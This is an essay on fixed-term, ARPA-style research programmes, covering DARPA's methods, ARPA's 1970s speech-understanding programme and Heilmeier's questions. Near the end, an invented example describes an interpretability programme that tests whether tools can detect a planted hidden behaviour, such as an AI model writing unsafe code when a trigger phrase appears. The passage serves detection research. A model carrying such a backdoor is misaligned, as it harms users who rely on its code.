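# Fixed-term research programmes, from DARPA to ARIA's Safeguarded AI

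## How a fixed-term research programme works

A fixed-term research programme is publicly funded research with an end date that the funder sets in advance. A government agency hires a specialist for a fixed term of a few years and gives that person a budget. The specialist chooses a problem, assembles research teams to work on it and drops the teams that aren't making progress. People who study research funding call this the ARPA model. It comes from the US Department of Defense, where President Eisenhower founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in early 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik.

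ARPA is now called DARPA (the D stands for Defense) and has a 2026 budget of $4.3bn. IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds research for the US intelligence agencies. ARPA-E, part of the US Department of Energy, funds new energy technology. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is the UK's version and began work in 2023. Its £59m Safeguarded AI programme, which set out to find mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave, is due to end in 2027.

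Much of the interest in fixed-term programmes is in how they stop projects. DARPA (2016), describing its own methods, complained that in many organisations projects "take on a life of their own" and keep using money without producing results. An end date is supposed to prevent that, but how much it does so depends on what exactly ends.

### From pitch to end date

The central figure is the programme manager (Programme Director at ARIA), who writes the plan, picks the teams and can redirect or end their work. Each DARPA manager's badge shows the date their appointment expires. DARPA advertised terms of four to six years in January 2009, and by 2016 it gave the usual term as three to five. The current term, according to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, is two years, with a possible extension to four. For people hired under the agency's special hiring authority, the U.S. Code's *Personnel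 management authority to attract experts in science, engineering* caps service at four years and lets the director add up to two more. Some managers stay that long, including Joshua Elliott, the interviewee in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, who held the job from 2017 to 2023.

A new manager's first task is to write a programme thesis, a claim about what research could achieve, how, and why now. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who came to DARPA on loan from Tufts University in 2011, described writing hers in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021). It concerned formal verification, which is machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Fisher thought such methods could keep hackers out of real vehicles, although the conventional wisdom was that they worked only on toy problems. The resulting programme, HACMS, cost $80m over four and a half years.

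DARPA programme managers spend months preparing to propose a programme. They answer a standard list of questions that George Heilmeier, ARPA's director in the mid-1970s, drew up. They then pitch to the Tech Council, which consists of the agency's leadership and the heads of its technical offices, with thirty minutes to make the case and thirty to answer questions. The director and deputy director make the final decision. DARPA says this is meant to avoid the lowest-common-denominator choices that committee votes can produce.

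The manager then turns the thesis into a public call for proposals, which often divides the work into technical areas (TAs), each with its own aim, budget and teams. DARPA calls a funded team a performer, and ARIA calls it a Creator. A panel of government experts helps the manager judge the proposals against published criteria. Open calls were less central in ARPA's early decades. The Good Science Project quotes Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote a history of DARPA's 1980s computing research, describing how managers in the 1960s and 1970s would phone a researcher they rated and more or less agree the project before any proposal arrived. Changes in the law, including the Competition in Contracting Act, ended this practice.

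Once the contracts are running, the manager visits laboratories, reads progress reports and brings the teams together in person. Fisher's list of things to watch for includes teams that need more resources, teams that need help working together, and approaches "that despite initial promise are no longer worth pursuing". Phase gates are the formal occasions for acting on such judgements, with scheduled decisions on whether a performer or a whole programme continues, changes or stops. A manager may start several performers on the same problem and carry only some into the next phase, which is called down-selection. Some programmes also pay for independent test and evaluation, in which a party not competing for the research money measures what the performers have achieved.

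Before a programme ends, its manager has to arrange the transition, handing the results to a company, a military service, another agency or a later programme that will continue the work. Matthew Hepburn, a DARPA manager in biotechnology, said in a 2016 account of the agency that getting a technology into military or commercial use can take as much as five or ten years. Programmes are designed to be shorter than that. DARPA's archived page *Our Research* gives an average of three to five years, and warns that the people who ran a finished programme may no longer be there to answer questions about it.

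So the programme's funding and the manager's appointment have separate end dates, which often differ. Fisher left DARPA in 2014, about halfway through HACMS, and the programme continued without her. This must happen often under today's appointment terms, because managers serve four years at most and spend the first part of that time winning approval and signing contracts. That leaves them enough time to finish a short programme, but hardly a five-year one.

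The description above is the textbook version. In *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, Cheney and Van Atta examined nine cases and concluded that the agency has no single process. Some managers inherit a programme from a predecessor. Others join to run something the director already wanted, which was common under Anthony Tether, the director for most of the 2000s. Cheney and Van Atta acknowledge that they did not pick their cases at random, but several of the managers they interviewed thought their own programme was the exception.

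### How it differs from a grant

The usual way to fund academic science is the peer-reviewed project grant. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the standard American example of a funder that works this way.

Under a grant, the funder may announce a broad theme, but the researcher chooses the problem. In the ARPA model, the programme manager chooses the problem and researchers bid to solve part of it. The manager does not fund an idea that doesn't serve the programme's thesis, even if it is very good.

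ARPA-style programmes and conventional grant funders differ less in how they choose teams than people tend to assume. Grant applicants assemble their own teams, and NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* explains that outside experts then rate each proposal for intellectual merit and wider benefits. NSF's staff weigh those ratings along with other factors, so the reviewers only advise. ARPA-style managers have more room to disagree with the experts. The law behind ARPA-E gives its managers significant discretion in recommending projects, which the National Academies contrast with strict reliance on reviewers' scores. Managers also have a different stake in the choice. Fisher found that reading proposals for her own programme felt nothing like reviewing for NSF, because its success depended on them. DARPA likes to tell the story of an engineer who promised vehicle armour five times better at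 protecting crews from roadside bombs. The experts it consulted called the idea crazy and thought a factor of two was probably the limit, but DARPA funded it anyway and got a factor of ten. DARPA chose this example itself, however, and an agency is unlikely to pick cases where the experts were right.

Ending a federal grant early without cause has traditionally been much harder than stopping work under the ARPA model, and US courts have blocked several recent attempts to do so. Proposed rules may change this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), the White House budget office and 41 other agencies and departments proposed new rules for federal awards in May 2026. One provision, which *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion, New Compliance Mandates* traces to the terms of ordinary government contracts, would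 let an agency end a grant that no longer advances its priorities. Grants would then be closer to the ARPA model only in being easier to stop, because the agency would hold that power rather than a specialist who follows the work from month to month.

Ending projects that fall short is part of a manager's job in the ARPA model, and ARPA-E's managers have a statutory duty to monitor projects and recommend which to end. In April 2015, the Congressional Research Service's *ARPA-E and the FY2016 Budget Request* (2015) cited news reports of 21 cancellations among more than 400 projects, or about one in twenty. That count understates the managers' control because it leaves out projects they shrank or redirected. An agency's leaders can also end a whole programme. At the end of 2015, DARPA stopped developing ALASA, a cheap satellite launcher that an aircraft would carry to high altitude, after tests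 showed that its propellant was dangerously volatile and while commercial rocket firms were cutting prices on their own. Congress can also intervene for reasons unrelated to whether the technology works. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) recounts how Congress restricted the money for Total Information Awareness, a DARPA programme to mine data for intelligence leads, after critics attacked it as an infringement of Americans' privacy.

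Unless someone decides otherwise, an ARPA-style programme ends and leaves no standing fund. For the work to continue with the agency's money, somebody has to write a new thesis and persuade the agency again. A grant also has an end date, but its holder can apply again to the same funding stream, which the same office will probably still be running. The National Academies make this contrast within the Department of Energy, where a "program" outside ARPA-E can be an activity of indefinite duration with long-term staff.

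### Which research the model suits

None of this makes the model a better way to fund research in general. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) examines where the model is suitable and finds that it needs flexible administration and managers with the authority to design programmes, select projects and manage them actively. DARPA itself puts the short tenure of its staff first. The two views are compatible if short tenure makes it acceptable to give one person so much discretion, because a manager with poor judgement will be gone in a few years.

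Azoulay and colleagues say the model suits mission-oriented research on nascent S-curves within an inefficient innovation system. Research is mission-oriented when it aims at a practical goal that someone can state beforehand, rather than following curiosity. An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the accumulated effort put into it. Performance typically improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as the approach nears its limits. A nascent curve is still near the bottom, where results look poor and nobody can be sure that progress will speed up. Higher up, companies can estimate the value of the next improvement and will often pay for it themselves. An innovation system is inefficient when good ideas fail to reach the people who could fund or use them, for example because the natural buyer does not want them.

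Stealth aircraft, one of Cheney and Van Atta's cases, fit every part of this pattern. The mission was to get past Soviet air defences. In the mid-1970s DARPA wanted to reduce aircraft's radar signatures by a factor of ten or more, but most manufacturers it approached could offer only slight reductions. The Air Force, the obvious customer, saw little value in an aircraft that would sacrifice so much performance, and had a new fighter of its own to protect from budget cuts. DARPA paid for a prototype, which flew in 1977, and the Air Force received its first operational stealth fighter in 1981.

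The case for the model is weaker if any one of these conditions is missing. Where a technology is mature, or buyers already pay for improvements, a public manager with a thesis adds little. The need for a mission causes a different problem in preparadigmatic research, meaning research in a field that does not yet agree on its basic concepts, problems or tests of success. It is hard to set a final test for a programme when researchers in the field disagree about what a right answer would look like.

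### Lock-in, and what an end date can reach

Lock-in means continuing a line of research because of past commitments when its present prospects would not justify starting it. A forty-year-old line of work is not locked in if a sensible funder coming to it fresh would still start it today. Lock-in is hard to spot from outside because anyone can see that work has continued, but whether a funder would start it today is a hypothetical question.

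In the simplest case, a single performer keeps its funding after a rival approach has pulled ahead, because it has a contract, trained staff and half-built equipment, and cutting it off feels like waste. An end date limits this directly because the contract expires, though a gate may end the funding sooner.

A programme can also become locked in to its manager's thesis. Managers come to an agency because they believe in an idea, spend months persuading its leadership, and then become the main judges of whether the idea is working. The end date guarantees that the programme's money will stop, but it doesn't stop a manager from backing a failing idea until then. The manager's own appointment may end sooner, and DARPA claims that this helps, because new managers have no loyalty to the ideas or performers they inherit and feel free to cut them. But a successor may already have ties to the previous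 manager. In one of Cheney and Van Atta's cases, a DARPA manager, Douglas Cochran, funded a pilot study in topological data analysis, a way of finding patterns in the shape of data. Cochran used the prospect of a larger programme to recruit Benjamin Mann from NSF, and coached Mann on the pitch. The pilot did well, so this was perhaps just good recruiting, but Mann did not come to the idea with a fresh view.

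DARPA often follows a promising short programme with another, and then another, in the same subject. William Bonvillian and Richard Van Atta call these "multigenerational programs", a phrase that appears in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*. Cheney and Van Atta found long-standing interests of this sort in mathematics, optoelectronics and artificial intelligence, where some new programmes resembled old ones that had failed, on the argument, sometimes correct, that the technology had since caught up. An end date cannot close such a line of programmes. It only forces a new pitch, and how useful that is depends on how closely the leadership examines the pitch. Programmes also don't always stop on time. Revolutionizing Prosthetics, a DARPA effort to build better artificial arms, began in 2006, cost more than $100m and was still running ten years later, when Cheney and Van Atta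 wrote.

An agency's end date for a programme doesn't directly stop work in the wider field, with its doctoral students, software, favourite test problems and careers. If other funders support the same work, it continues. If the agency was the main funder, its departure can do a lot of damage to sound research as well as stale. Some people also move between the field and the agency. Cheney and Van Atta describe many DARPA managers as "recruited and recycled through a small community", so the people who make or judge the next pitch may have built their careers on the previous programme.

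DARPA wants the field to outlast the programme. In 2016, programme manager Dan Patt told people writing about the agency, "The project ends but the community has lasting value." A research community that continues after the funding ends may be a successful transition or a case of lock-in. To tell which, one would have to know whether anyone starting today would choose to do that work.

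## Speech understanding and ARPA's retreat from AI in the 1970s

Speech Understanding Research was an early AI programme with a fixed end date and a written test of success. ARPA ran it from 1971 to 1976. The aim was to build a computer that could respond correctly to a whole spoken sentence. A team at Carnegie Mellon University passed the test with a system called Harpy, but ARPA did not fund a follow-on programme.

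### The target

In 1971 computers could recognise single words from a short list if the speaker paused between them. Connected speech was much harder, because people run words together and pronounce them differently depending on what comes next. Researchers in the field were also on the defensive after John Pierce of Bell Laboratories published a pessimistic assessment of it in 1969.

ARPA first asked a group of specialists to build, within three years, a system that would understand any speaker in real time, in noisy surroundings, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. At a workshop in November 1975, Bill Woods of the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) recalled that the specialists had refused, but thought a more modest system had a good chance if ARPA allowed five years (Science Applications, Inc., *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop*, 1975).

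*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reproduces the group's target. The system had to accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers of General American English, in a quiet room with a good microphone, and could adjust slightly to each speaker. It needed a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a semantic error rate below 10%, and could take a few times as long as the speaker did, on a machine running 100 million instructions per second. A semantic error meant that the computer got the request wrong, so it could mishear a word and still pass. The group also allowed "a highly artificial syntax and highly constrained task", which left each team free to decide what its users could say. Woods and Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon both belonged to the group that set the target, and then worked on competing systems to meet it.

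The programme's thesis was that knowledge of language could make up for unclear sound. In early experiments that supported it, researchers asked people to read sentences from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. Using the spectrograms alone, they mislabelled about a quarter of the sounds. When they could also search the vocabulary by computer and consider which words made sense together, they identified 96% of the words. In most of the remaining mistakes, they confused "a" and "the".

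### From five systems to three

According to Lea's *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions*, the programme cost $15m. Five groups built systems: Carnegie Mellon, BBN, the System Development Corporation (SDC), the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Four others, including Haskins Laboratories and Sperry Univac, did supporting research on the sounds and rhythm of speech. Lincoln and SRI tested preliminary systems in 1974. Only three teams were left by the end, because SRI was working with SDC and Lincoln had no system in the final tests.

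A 20% budget cut also narrowed the programme. Each team had planned to try its system on two subjects, and ARPA wanted the second to be the same for everyone so that it could compare the results. The cut ended this plan, and BBN and the SDC–SRI team each worked on only one subject. ARPA also told the teams to pick subjects closer to military needs, so SDC and SRI worked on retrieving data about the status of military forces. The programme manager, Major Dave Carlstrom, thought this was useful for selling the budget but not essential to the science.

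Carlstrom had taken over about a year before the workshop, and admitted he had known "practically nothing about speech" at the start. His predecessor, J.C.R. Licklider, had left one instruction, to develop better ways of measuring results. Ten months before the final test, the programme still had no test plan. When Bruno Beek of the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory, asked about one, Reddy replied that they had discussed it but nothing had come of it. Carlstrom said the teams had "defined their own game" and that the only systematic test would be on the terms each had chosen. Even the number of speakers was unsettled. The target was "many", and Reddy expected five to ten.

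### How Harpy passed

Carnegie Mellon entered two systems and put more effort into Hearsay-II. In that system, separate programs for syllables, words and grammar posted hypotheses to a shared database, called a blackboard, and built on one another's results.

Harpy did most of this combining in advance. Its builders turned the grammar into a network of words, replaced each word with its possible pronunciations, and adjusted the joins for the way neighbouring words blur together. Every route through the network was a sentence a user was allowed to say. The network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours of computer time to compile.

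To recognise a sentence, Harpy split the recording into short segments. For each segment in turn, it scored how well the sounds so far matched each route it was still following, then dropped every route that scored too far below the best one. This method is called beam search. If the grammar allowed "please help me" and "please show me", Harpy would follow both until one fitted the sounds much better, then drop the other. It typically had to match only about 3% of the network's nodes.

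The table gives the results from September 1976. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows at each point in a sentence, so a higher figure generally means a harder language. Computing is measured in millions of instructions per second of speech, and the target allowed about 300.

| System | Builder | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Semantic errors | Computing |
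|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 22 | 1 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | BBN | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC system | SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the target. Hearsay-II's 9% error rate amounts to two sentences out of 22, and Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives 16% for the same grammar on about 100 sentences. The two Carnegie Mellon systems had the same task and test data, so Harpy's lead over Hearsay-II is real. Erman and colleagues attribute it partly to Harpy's wider search and partly to more testing and tuning. Harpy needed little computation, so its builders could test it far more often, while Hearsay-II went through a major redesign only weeks before the deadline.

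The comparison with BBN and SDC is much less informative. BBN's system answered questions about travel planning, in a language whose branching factor was six times Harpy's. Lea thought BBN and SDC had aimed at a larger part of spoken English and run out of time to test and refine their systems. There was no agreed way to decide whether 50% on a hard task was better than 95% on a much easier one. Most of the reviewers were also insiders. Dennis Klatt, who published a well-known review of the programme in 1977, had sat on the study group that wrote the target, and Lea had worked for one of the supporting contractors.

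### Why there was no follow-on

One explanation is that Harpy's narrow grammar disappointed ARPA. Restricting the grammar did reduce errors. In one experiment with Hearsay-II, the system misunderstood 2 of 34 sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words and a tight grammar. Raising the vocabulary to 1,011 words doubled the errors to 4, but keeping 250 words and loosening the grammar raised them to 7. These are small numbers, but they suggest that a 1,000-word vocabulary was less impressive than it sounded. Still, the 1971 target had explicitly allowed an artificial grammar, so Harpy's was within ARPA's terms.

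Computing cost is a weaker explanation for stopping the research, although it was a good reason not to install Harpy in an office in 1976. Reddy put the cost at $5 per sentence, and Harpy usually took longer to process a sentence than a person took to say it. A richer language would also have needed a much bigger network. But Harpy needed less than a tenth of the computing that the target allowed, computers were getting cheaper, and Reddy's group soon had a version running on a minicomputer with similar speed and accuracy.

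The timing of the cut suggests that ARPA's priorities had changed. At the workshop in November 1975, Carlstrom said that the budget for the 1977 fiscal year was already set and that ARPA would not be able to fund speech research at its previous level. Nobody saw Harpy's results until ten months later, so they can't have prompted the cut. The researchers had already written a plan for a follow-on programme, and Carlstrom hoped that money might be available in 1978. Harpy's limits may have counted against the plan by then. But under George Heilmeier, its director from 1975, ARPA was also becoming less willing to pay for AI without a clear military use.

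Speech understanding had no such use to offer. Beek complained that military research managers had "not gotten one thing out of the system so far", and some of them already had simpler technology that worked. The Navy, for example, had a training system for air traffic controllers that recognised a fixed set of phrases 95% to 100% of the time. Mark Medress of Sperry Univac, who spoke for the follow-on plan, admitted that its writers had to guess at the applications. Carlstrom also worried about success, because some ARPA managers had heard that the Post Office already used speech recognition, and he said that seeing a success like that made them want to stop funding research in the area altogether.

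ARPA probably did not fund a follow-on because money was tight, priorities had changed and no military user would argue for the work. The written test gave the researchers a definite goal, but passing it did not win them a military user's support.

### Mansfield, Lighthill and the "AI winter"

Congress had meanwhile been pressing the military to justify its research spending. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct relationship to a military function, though Congress softened the wording a year later. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, instead describes a 1973 law that restricted ARPA in this way, and links it to Vietnam-era concern about military power over university research. Whichever date is used, the law did not end ARPA's support for AI outright, since the speech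 programme began after the 1969 amendment and continued for three years after 1973. The law probably did more to change how managers had to defend their programmes, which fits the pressure on the speech teams to find military subjects.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to report on AI. Haigh writes that the council did this specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. Lighthill's report, published in 1973, supported practical work on industrial automation and research into how the brain works, but opposed funding ambitious attempts to combine the two in a science of machine intelligence. This was a harsher way to stop research than setting an end date. ARPA's teams had known since 1971 when their programme would finish and what they had to achieve, whereas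 Michie's laboratory faced a review whose sponsor already had a result in mind.

Popular histories often combine the Lighthill report and ARPA's cuts into a "first AI winter", lasting from about 1974 to 1980, in which governments lost faith in AI and the field shrank. An article in Communications of the ACM disputes this with membership figures for SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society. SIGART grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, far faster than the society as a whole. A follow-up column in the same magazine places the real AI winter after the collapse of a government-funded boom in the 1980s.

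The membership figures are good evidence that interest in AI kept growing, but joining a society costs little, and the figures don't show how many people had research money. ARPA had reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. Cuts there could badly hurt a few laboratories while AI spread through many other universities. Those laboratories also produced many of the people who later wrote the field's memoirs, which may be why their bad years came to be remembered as bad years for the whole field. Lighthill's influence outside Britain is also uncertain, because the American cuts had their own causes.

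### What was lost and what lasted

Before the programme ended, ARPA could have kept Harpy's team and dropped the others. When it ended, there was no money set aside for any team, however well its system had performed. Carnegie Mellon stopped active development of Hearsay-II's speech system at the end of 1976, although the system's builders thought it had plenty of room to improve.

Much of the science also went unused. Lea reported that the teams left some findings out of their systems in the final rush, and that nobody had turned some of the supporting laboratories' work into usable algorithms. One example was prosody, the stress, rhythm and intonation of speech, which Lea's own research suggested could help a computer find the boundaries between phrases. Lea also wanted someone to catalogue the programme's recordings, transcriptions and software so that later researchers would not have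 to recreate them. Carlstrom had hoped to spend a year taking the finished systems apart to learn which components worked, and compared the systems to moon rocks that someone still had to study. ARPA and the armed services paid for a review, which began in July 1977, but it was far smaller than a new research programme.

Some of the work continued under other names. Carlstrom expected research on understanding written language to get its own funding, and ARPA already had a separate programme on compressing speech for transmission. Researchers applied Hearsay-II's blackboard design to interpreting images and working out protein structures from crystals.

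Harpy's most lasting contribution to speech recognition was beam search. Harpy took its network from Dragon, a system James Baker had demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in 1974. Dragon used a Markov model, which represents speech as a series of hidden states, with a probability for each move from one state to the next. It searched every possible route, so it was accurate for its time but slow. Harpy kept the single network, left out the probabilities of moving between states, and used beam search to reduce the computation.

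Reddy noted in 1977 that Carnegie Mellon's later systems no longer used the Markov model, but from the 1980s until neural networks took over in the 2010s, most speech recognisers used hidden Markov models, usually with some form of beam search to keep the computation manageable. This was only partly due to Harpy, because IBM was developing statistical speech recognition in the same years with its own money. Baker later co-founded Dragon Systems, which sold dictation software to the public.

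## Heilmeier's questions and his dispute with AI researchers

George Heilmeier, who became ARPA's director at the start of 1975, left the agency a list of questions that it still uses to judge proposed programmes. DARPA calls the list the Heilmeier Catechism, after the question-and-answer books that churches use to teach doctrine. Heilmeier, an electronics researcher, had invented the liquid crystal display at RCA in the 1960s. At ARPA he wanted to know what the agency was getting for its money, and the AI laboratories objected to how he tried to find out.

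### The eight questions

Heilmeier (2007) said in an interview that the questions came out of arguments among the agency's staff over which projects to keep. The staff criticised one another's work, then agreed on a standard set of questions. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* now lists eight, and each answer commits the proposer to something.

1. "What are you trying to do? Articulate your objectives using absolutely no jargon." The proposer has to state an aim that outsiders can understand, so that they can also see later whether the programme missed it.
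2. "How is it done today, and what are the limits of current practice?" The answer sets a baseline. Someone who has described the best existing method can't later present matching it as an achievement.
3. "What is new in your approach", and why should it work? The proposer has to back a particular idea and give a reason for believing in it. This is most of a programme thesis.
4. "Who cares? If you are successful, what difference will it make?" The proposer has to name somebody who would benefit, and the agency can go and ask them.
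5. "What are the risks?" The proposer has to admit how the work could fail. Heilmeier also wanted a plan for reducing the risks.
6. "How much will it cost?" This commits the proposer to a budget.
7. "How long will it take?" This commits the proposer to an end date.
8. "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?" The proposer has to say what would count as success before there are any results to explain away.

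The wording of Heilmeier's questions varies. The National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2017) has a version that covers payoffs as well as risks. In Heilmeier's own version of the fourth question, the proposer had to say what difference complete success would make to national security, which was the difficult part for the AI laboratories in 1975. DARPA's current wording omits national security, which makes the list easier for other agencies to borrow. ARPA-H (2024), the American health research agency, uses nearly the same text as DARPA.

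Heilmeier could insist on answers because no ARPA project got its money until the director had signed an order for it. Some earlier directors had stopped reading these orders. Heilmeier read them all, wrote comments and sent them back. If a manager replied that Heilmeier had misunderstood, he walked to the manager's office to argue.

### The dispute with the laboratories

The AI laboratories could not easily find money elsewhere. Most federal support for AI came from ARPA and other parts of the Defense Department, according to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The laboratories were also used to the approach of J.C.R. Licklider, the psychologist who first ran ARPA's computing office in the early 1960s. He looked for the best people interested in computing and gave them money. When he returned to the office in January 1974, he found much less freedom. According to Telepolis'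 *Creating the Needed Interface*, Heilmeier's predecessor, Stephen Lukasik, already believed that a proposal without milestones was not a proposal. Stanford had to restructure a proposal that Licklider thought was full of good ideas.

So the laboratories had met demands for scheduled results before Heilmeier arrived. He pressed them much harder to find a military customer.

Licklider described the new pressure in a long message to the heads of the main AI laboratories, which he began on Easter Sunday 1975 and sent three days later. ARPA had by then spent more than $50m on basic AI research. Licklider (1975) wrote in *Retransmission of 'Easter Message' Earlier Sent to 'Ernest'* that when anyone asked what national defence had gained from it, most people answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". He thought this was unfair, because AI research had contributed to time-sharing, which lets many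 people use one computer at once, and had produced programs that matched human experts in some areas. But he thought defence administrators were looking for intelligent weapons.

Licklider thought it obvious that computers able to understand ordinary language would matter enormously to the military. Heilmeier wanted to know which Pentagon office needed them and would pay for them now. His list of useful jobs for the computing office included reading Morse code through interference, picking out key words in speech, and helping with sonar. Licklider's own list included interpreting photographs automatically and guiding poorly trained mechanics through complicated repairs. These aims were also practical, but most would have taken longer.

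After meeting Heilmeier again on the Monday, Licklider reported definite terms. ARPA would stop funding AI in "an open-ended stream-of-research way" and redirect most of the work towards testing what AI could already do for the military. It wanted the National Science Foundation, or a similar agency, to take over the basic research or pay a larger share of it. The office's overall AI budget would stay the same for now, but it would also have to cover applications. Some laboratories would get extensions of perhaps six months while they changed direction.

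Licklider saw only two workable choices, to leave and fight or to stay and join in, and he proposed the second. He wanted the office to add companies and military laboratories to the universities it worked with, so that new ideas would reach users in three years instead of thirty. He conceded that basic computer science was probably "playing so much to itself" that it suffered.

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, was less willing to adapt. His group worked on formal reasoning, which meant getting computers to represent and check logical arguments. In August 1975, Licklider wrote to McCarthy that headquarters would not spend so much on this, because understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on tangible defence problems. McCarthy (1975), in *Reaction to reaction*, answered that formal reasoning was one of AI's fundamental problems and that only Stanford was pursuing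 it. If necessary, he would give up ARPA's money and carry on with paper studies. He also suggested that ARPA ask outside scientists whether applied AI needed a core of basic research. This was reasonable, because Pentagon offices could say what they needed but were poorly placed to judge which basic research might eventually supply it.

Heilmeier remembered the laboratories as unwilling to account for their work. He said researchers told him that their job was basic research and his was to get them the money. He replied that they sent him no reports from which he could judge their progress, and expected funding without submitting interesting proposals. They eventually agreed that the researchers would work on some near-term problems and ARPA would keep paying for basic research. One group tried to identify Morse operators from their individual style of tapping, and another tried to automate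 the reading of sonar traces, which a few skilled Navy staff could do by eye. Heilmeier thought both groups did reasonably well, and he could tell Congress that AI was doing something useful.

Marvin Denicoff, who funded computer science at the Office of Naval Research, remembered a much harsher fight. In his account, quoted by Telepolis, Heilmeier wanted to eliminate AI research and called in the Jasons, a group of academic scientists who advise the Pentagon, to examine the field. Denicoff recalled that after a bitter political struggle, Heilmeier settled for ending the speech programme. ARPA had other reasons for ending it, including a tight budget, so its closure is weak evidence that Heilmeier wanted to eliminate AI research altogether.

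Documents from the time fit the bargain better. In early October 1975 Stanford's AI laboratory expected ARPA to keep funding it at about the same level for the next 18 months. Messages that month from Dave Russell, of ARPA's computing office, still listed formal reasoning at both Stanford and MIT among the basic AI work for which ARPA wanted plans. Research on computer vision and automatic programming had moved into separate programmes with more practical names. The laboratories had to write milestones running to 1980, but Russell accepted that the later ones would be more general. Basic AI research at Stanford therefore survived Heilmeier's first year, although McCarthy had less say over it. He complained that he was becoming an administrator with no chance to judge which lines of research were most promising.

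Licklider later softened too. He decided that Heilmeier had been "educatable" and that a presentation suited to a physicist might have persuaded him. Heilmeier went on to promote AI at the electronics company Texas Instruments.

### Which answers can stop a programme

Most of the answers to Heilmeier's eight questions help an agency decide whether to start a programme. A clear aim, a new idea and a user who wants the result usually look just as good two years later, even if the research isn't working. The limits on cost and duration do end a programme, but they apply equally to successful and failing ones.

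An agency could also ask some of the opening questions again. When commercial rocket companies cut their prices during DARPA's ALASA launcher programme, the answer to how people launched satellites "today" changed, and the case for ALASA got weaker. But somebody has to think of asking again, whereas an exam has a set date and, if the proposer has written it properly, a result that would count as failure.

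An invented example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose an agency is considering a programme in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. The programme aims to find out whether a model has a hidden behaviour, such as writing unsafe code whenever a certain phrase appears. Today, testers send the model many prompts and watch what it does, so they can easily miss a behaviour that none of the prompts trigger. The proposed tools would look for traces of the behaviour in the model's internal activity, and the proposer has seen such traces in small models. Companies deciding whether to release a model would care. The main risk is that the traces become too faint to find in larger models. The programme would cost £40m over four years.

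Now suppose the proposer writes that the mid-term exam is "significant progress in understanding hidden behaviours" and the final exam is "tools that give developers useful insight". After two years the team has published thirty papers and found internal structures that nobody had described before. The manager, who believes in the idea, calls this significant progress and releases the other £20m. A sceptic on the agency's staff may think the tools don't work, but has no agreed result to point to.

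In a better mid-term exam, independent testers might prepare 40 models, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to plant a hidden behaviour in it. The interpretability team would have two weeks to classify the models without seeing the answers. A rival team would get the same time and computing power but could only send prompts. To pass, the interpretability team would have to classify at least 30 models correctly, and at least five more than the rival team.

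Suppose it gets 24 right and the rival gets 27. Someone guessing at random would score 24 or more about 13% of the time, but 30 or more only about once in 900 attempts, so a score of 24 is barely evidence that the tools do anything. The team has failed on both counts, even though it has produced the same thirty papers. The manager can still ask to continue, perhaps because the tools worked well on one kind of behaviour, but now has to explain why one of the programme's own conditions no longer matters. The default has changed from continuing to stopping, with £20m unspent. If three teams had entered and one had scored 33 and beaten the rival by six, the manager could keep that team and drop the others.

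The exam's pass mark is somewhat arbitrary. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident in training, so a pass would be weaker evidence than a failure. The exam also requires the testers to know the right answers, which they often would not in alignment research.

### Can anyone schedule a discovery?

Les Earnest, who helped run Stanford's laboratory during the dispute, later said that "there's no way to schedule discoveries". If he is right, Heilmeier's questions favour work whose payoff the proposer can describe in advance, and push researchers towards safe improvements. For example, headquarters saw little military value in McCarthy's work on getting machines to handle formal proofs, yet in the 2010s, more than 35 years later, DARPA was paying for machine-checked proofs in HACMS, Kathleen Fisher's vehicle-security programme. HACMS drew on far more than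 McCarthy's work, but an ARPA official in 1975 could hardly have predicted it when answering Heilmeier's question "Who cares?"

The usual reply is that Heilmeier wanted a test, which does not require certainty. A proposer who has to list the risks can say that the idea will probably fail. Heilmeier's own invention, the liquid-crystal display, is a fair example. He admitted that his team at RCA had stumbled on the effects that made the display possible, but the team had known it wanted a flat screen that ran on the low voltages of integrated circuits. It could easily have written a test for such a screen, even though it could not have scheduled the discovery.

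This answers Earnest only where researchers know what they want to build, and even then the exam can be set for the wrong date. Heilmeier backed a project in "adaptive command and control", which would let a commander query many databases and get a quick answer. He had no idea how to build it, and it did not deliver while he was director. He later saw it as an early version of the search engine. That may give ARPA too much credit, but the project would have failed a strict exam in 1977. He also wondered whether he should have spent more time on computer science, which needed inventions that took longer to arrive.

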